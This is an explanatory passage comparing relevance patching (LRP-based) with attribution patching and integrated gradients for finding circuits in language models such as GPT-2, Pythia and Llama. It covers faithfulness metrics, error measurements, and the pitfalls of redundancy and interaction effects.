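Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list fixed attention weights among LRP's available rules, but they did not use that rule in these tests. For linear layers they used LRP-0, which leaves the gradient unchanged. On the GPT-2 and Pythia models, they changed the gradient only by treating the denominators in normalisation as constants and replacing the slope of each GELU with the ratio f(z)/z. On the Qwen2 and Gemma2 models, they also used the half-rule for gates. The whole improvement on GPT-2 large must therefore come from the normalisation and GELU changes, which the researchers did not test separately.

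Normalisation is a plausible source. Neel Nanda, who proposed attribution patching and co-wrote the later paper, had already blamed it for poor estimates in the residual stream. In the earlier example, a layer divides the activations (3, 4) by their length, 5, so the first output is 0.6. Replacing them with (5, 0), which has the same length, raises that output by 0.4, to 1. The ordinary gradient predicts a rise of 0.128 × 2 + 0.096 × 4 = 0.64, while treating the denominator as constant gives the exact change, 2/5 = 0.4.

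Treating the denominator as constant is exact whenever the old and new activations have the same length. But if the replacement were (6, 8), the output would stay at 0.6. The ordinary gradient would correctly predict no change, while the LRP version would predict a change of 0.6. The rule should therefore help most when the two prompts produce activations of similar length, which is likely if the prompts differ only in who gave the ball.

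The GELU change is harder to judge. If a neuron's pre-activation drops from 2 to −1, its activation falls by 2.11. The gradient predicts a fall of 3.26 and the ratio a fall of 2.93. If the pre-activation instead rises from −1 to 2, the activation rises by 2.11, but the gradient predicts a fall of 0.25 and the ratio a rise of 0.48. The ratio is closer in both cases, but its errors are still large.

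### Circuits found with relevance patching

Researchers use these scores to find circuits, small sets of components that together perform a task. To test a circuit, they keep its activations and replace all the others with averages over a dataset. Faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that survives:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the performance measure, and "nothing" means that every component is set to its average activation. A perfect circuit scores 1. Completeness is the same formula computed for everything outside the circuit, and it should be 0 because no other part of the model should be able to do the task.

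Rezaei Jafari and colleagues searched Pythia-70M for circuits that match verbs to their subjects. They used 300 examples to find the circuits and 100 others to test them. Relevance patching and integrated gradients found about equally faithful circuits among the features of sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few learned patterns. Among individual neurons, relevance patching found more faithful circuits. It also needed one backward pass, while integrated gradients used ten steps.

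In 2026, Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, this time also fixing the attention weights. Relevance patching found better circuits than integrated gradients in almost all settings, except with autoencoder features from the residual stream, where it brought no improvement. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on 40 new sentence pairs per task. The final test ran the original model with real replacements, so this result doesn't depend on LRP's assumptions being correct.

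They then looked for neurons involved in answering questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. For that question, they sorted 23 high-scoring neurons into six groups by descriptions of what activates them, and scaled each group's activations up or down. The model's top answer changed for five of the groups but not for the sixth, whose neurons respond to the concept of a state. A component can therefore have a high score even if intervening on it doesn't change the answer.

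*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) accounts for this problem by using relevance patching to generate hypotheses about which neurons matter. Its version uses no second prompt and multiplies each activation by the modified gradient, so the reference is again zero.

### How large the errors are

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the error of attribution patching on models with up to 9 billion parameters. They averaged the error over the five components with the largest true effects, then divided it by the range of true effects. On Llama 3.1 8B, the result was 20% for the task with two names and 53% for recalling facts. In GPT-2, one attention head ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by its estimated effect.

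For a change δ in a component's activation, the error is approximately

½ δᵀHδ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure. The term describes how the slope changes as the activation moves. Adding it to the estimate reduced the error on the two-names task to 8%, and doing so in five smaller steps reduced it to 4%. On factual recall, even the five steps left an error of 49%.

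Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from the layers after the patched component. The whole network's curvature was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. This favours LRP's approach in principle, since its rules change the slope at every later normalisation and activation function. But Zhang and Wang also expect normalisation to be nearly linear in ordinary use, which would make it an unlikely source of relevance patching's gains. They left relevance patching out of their comparison because it scores components at a different level of detail. Switching on one LRP rule at a time would help to show where the gains come from.

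A user can also measure some of the effects exactly. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in an example on GPT-2, and that many errors on a single prompt have the same sign. They therefore measured a small sample with activation patching and shifted all the other estimates by the sample's median error. On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with checking the largest estimates for the same amount of time. They corrected estimates from ordinary gradients, but LRP scores could be checked the same way.

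### Unusual inputs, redundancy and interaction

Activation patching is the standard for judging these estimates, but both it and the removal tests have weaknesses. Scattering black pixels over a photograph or setting some activations to zero may produce inputs or internal states unlike any in training. The output may then change because of this unfamiliarity rather than because the missing part mattered. You et al. acknowledge this problem with hiding tokens from BERT.

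Values from a second prompt are individually more realistic, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that they may be incompatible with the rest of the computation. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the choice of replacement values can undermine a circuit's faithfulness. It proposes a stricter test, which requires proof that a circuit stays faithful for every value the other components could take over a continuous range of inputs.

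When components are redundant, the measured effect of replacing one depends on the direction of the replacement. Suppose the output is max(a, b), with a = b = 3 on the first prompt and a = b = 0 on the second. Copying the second value of a into the first run changes nothing, because b keeps the output at 3. Copying the first value into the second run raises the output from 0 to 3, which is the entire difference between the runs. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues copy activations from the altered prompt into the original run, while *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses relevance patching to estimate the effect of copying in the opposite direction, so the two sets of scores approximate different quantities.

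Replacing inputs or activations one at a time also misses their interactions. If the output is x₁x₂ and the inputs change from (2, 3) to (3, 4), changing only x₁ raises the output by 3 and changing only x₂ raises it by 2, but changing both raises it by 6. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues caution that accurate estimates of single effects don't guarantee a faithful circuit when many components are replaced together. Scores that must add up to the output divide such joint effects among the inputs, as with min(x₁, x₂), so they would still disagree somewhat with single removals even if the propagation rule were perfect.

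*From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends combining interventions. The evidence for a circuit is strong if restoring its activations restores the behaviour, removing them destroys it, a simpler replacement for the circuit preserves it, and the results hold on new examples.
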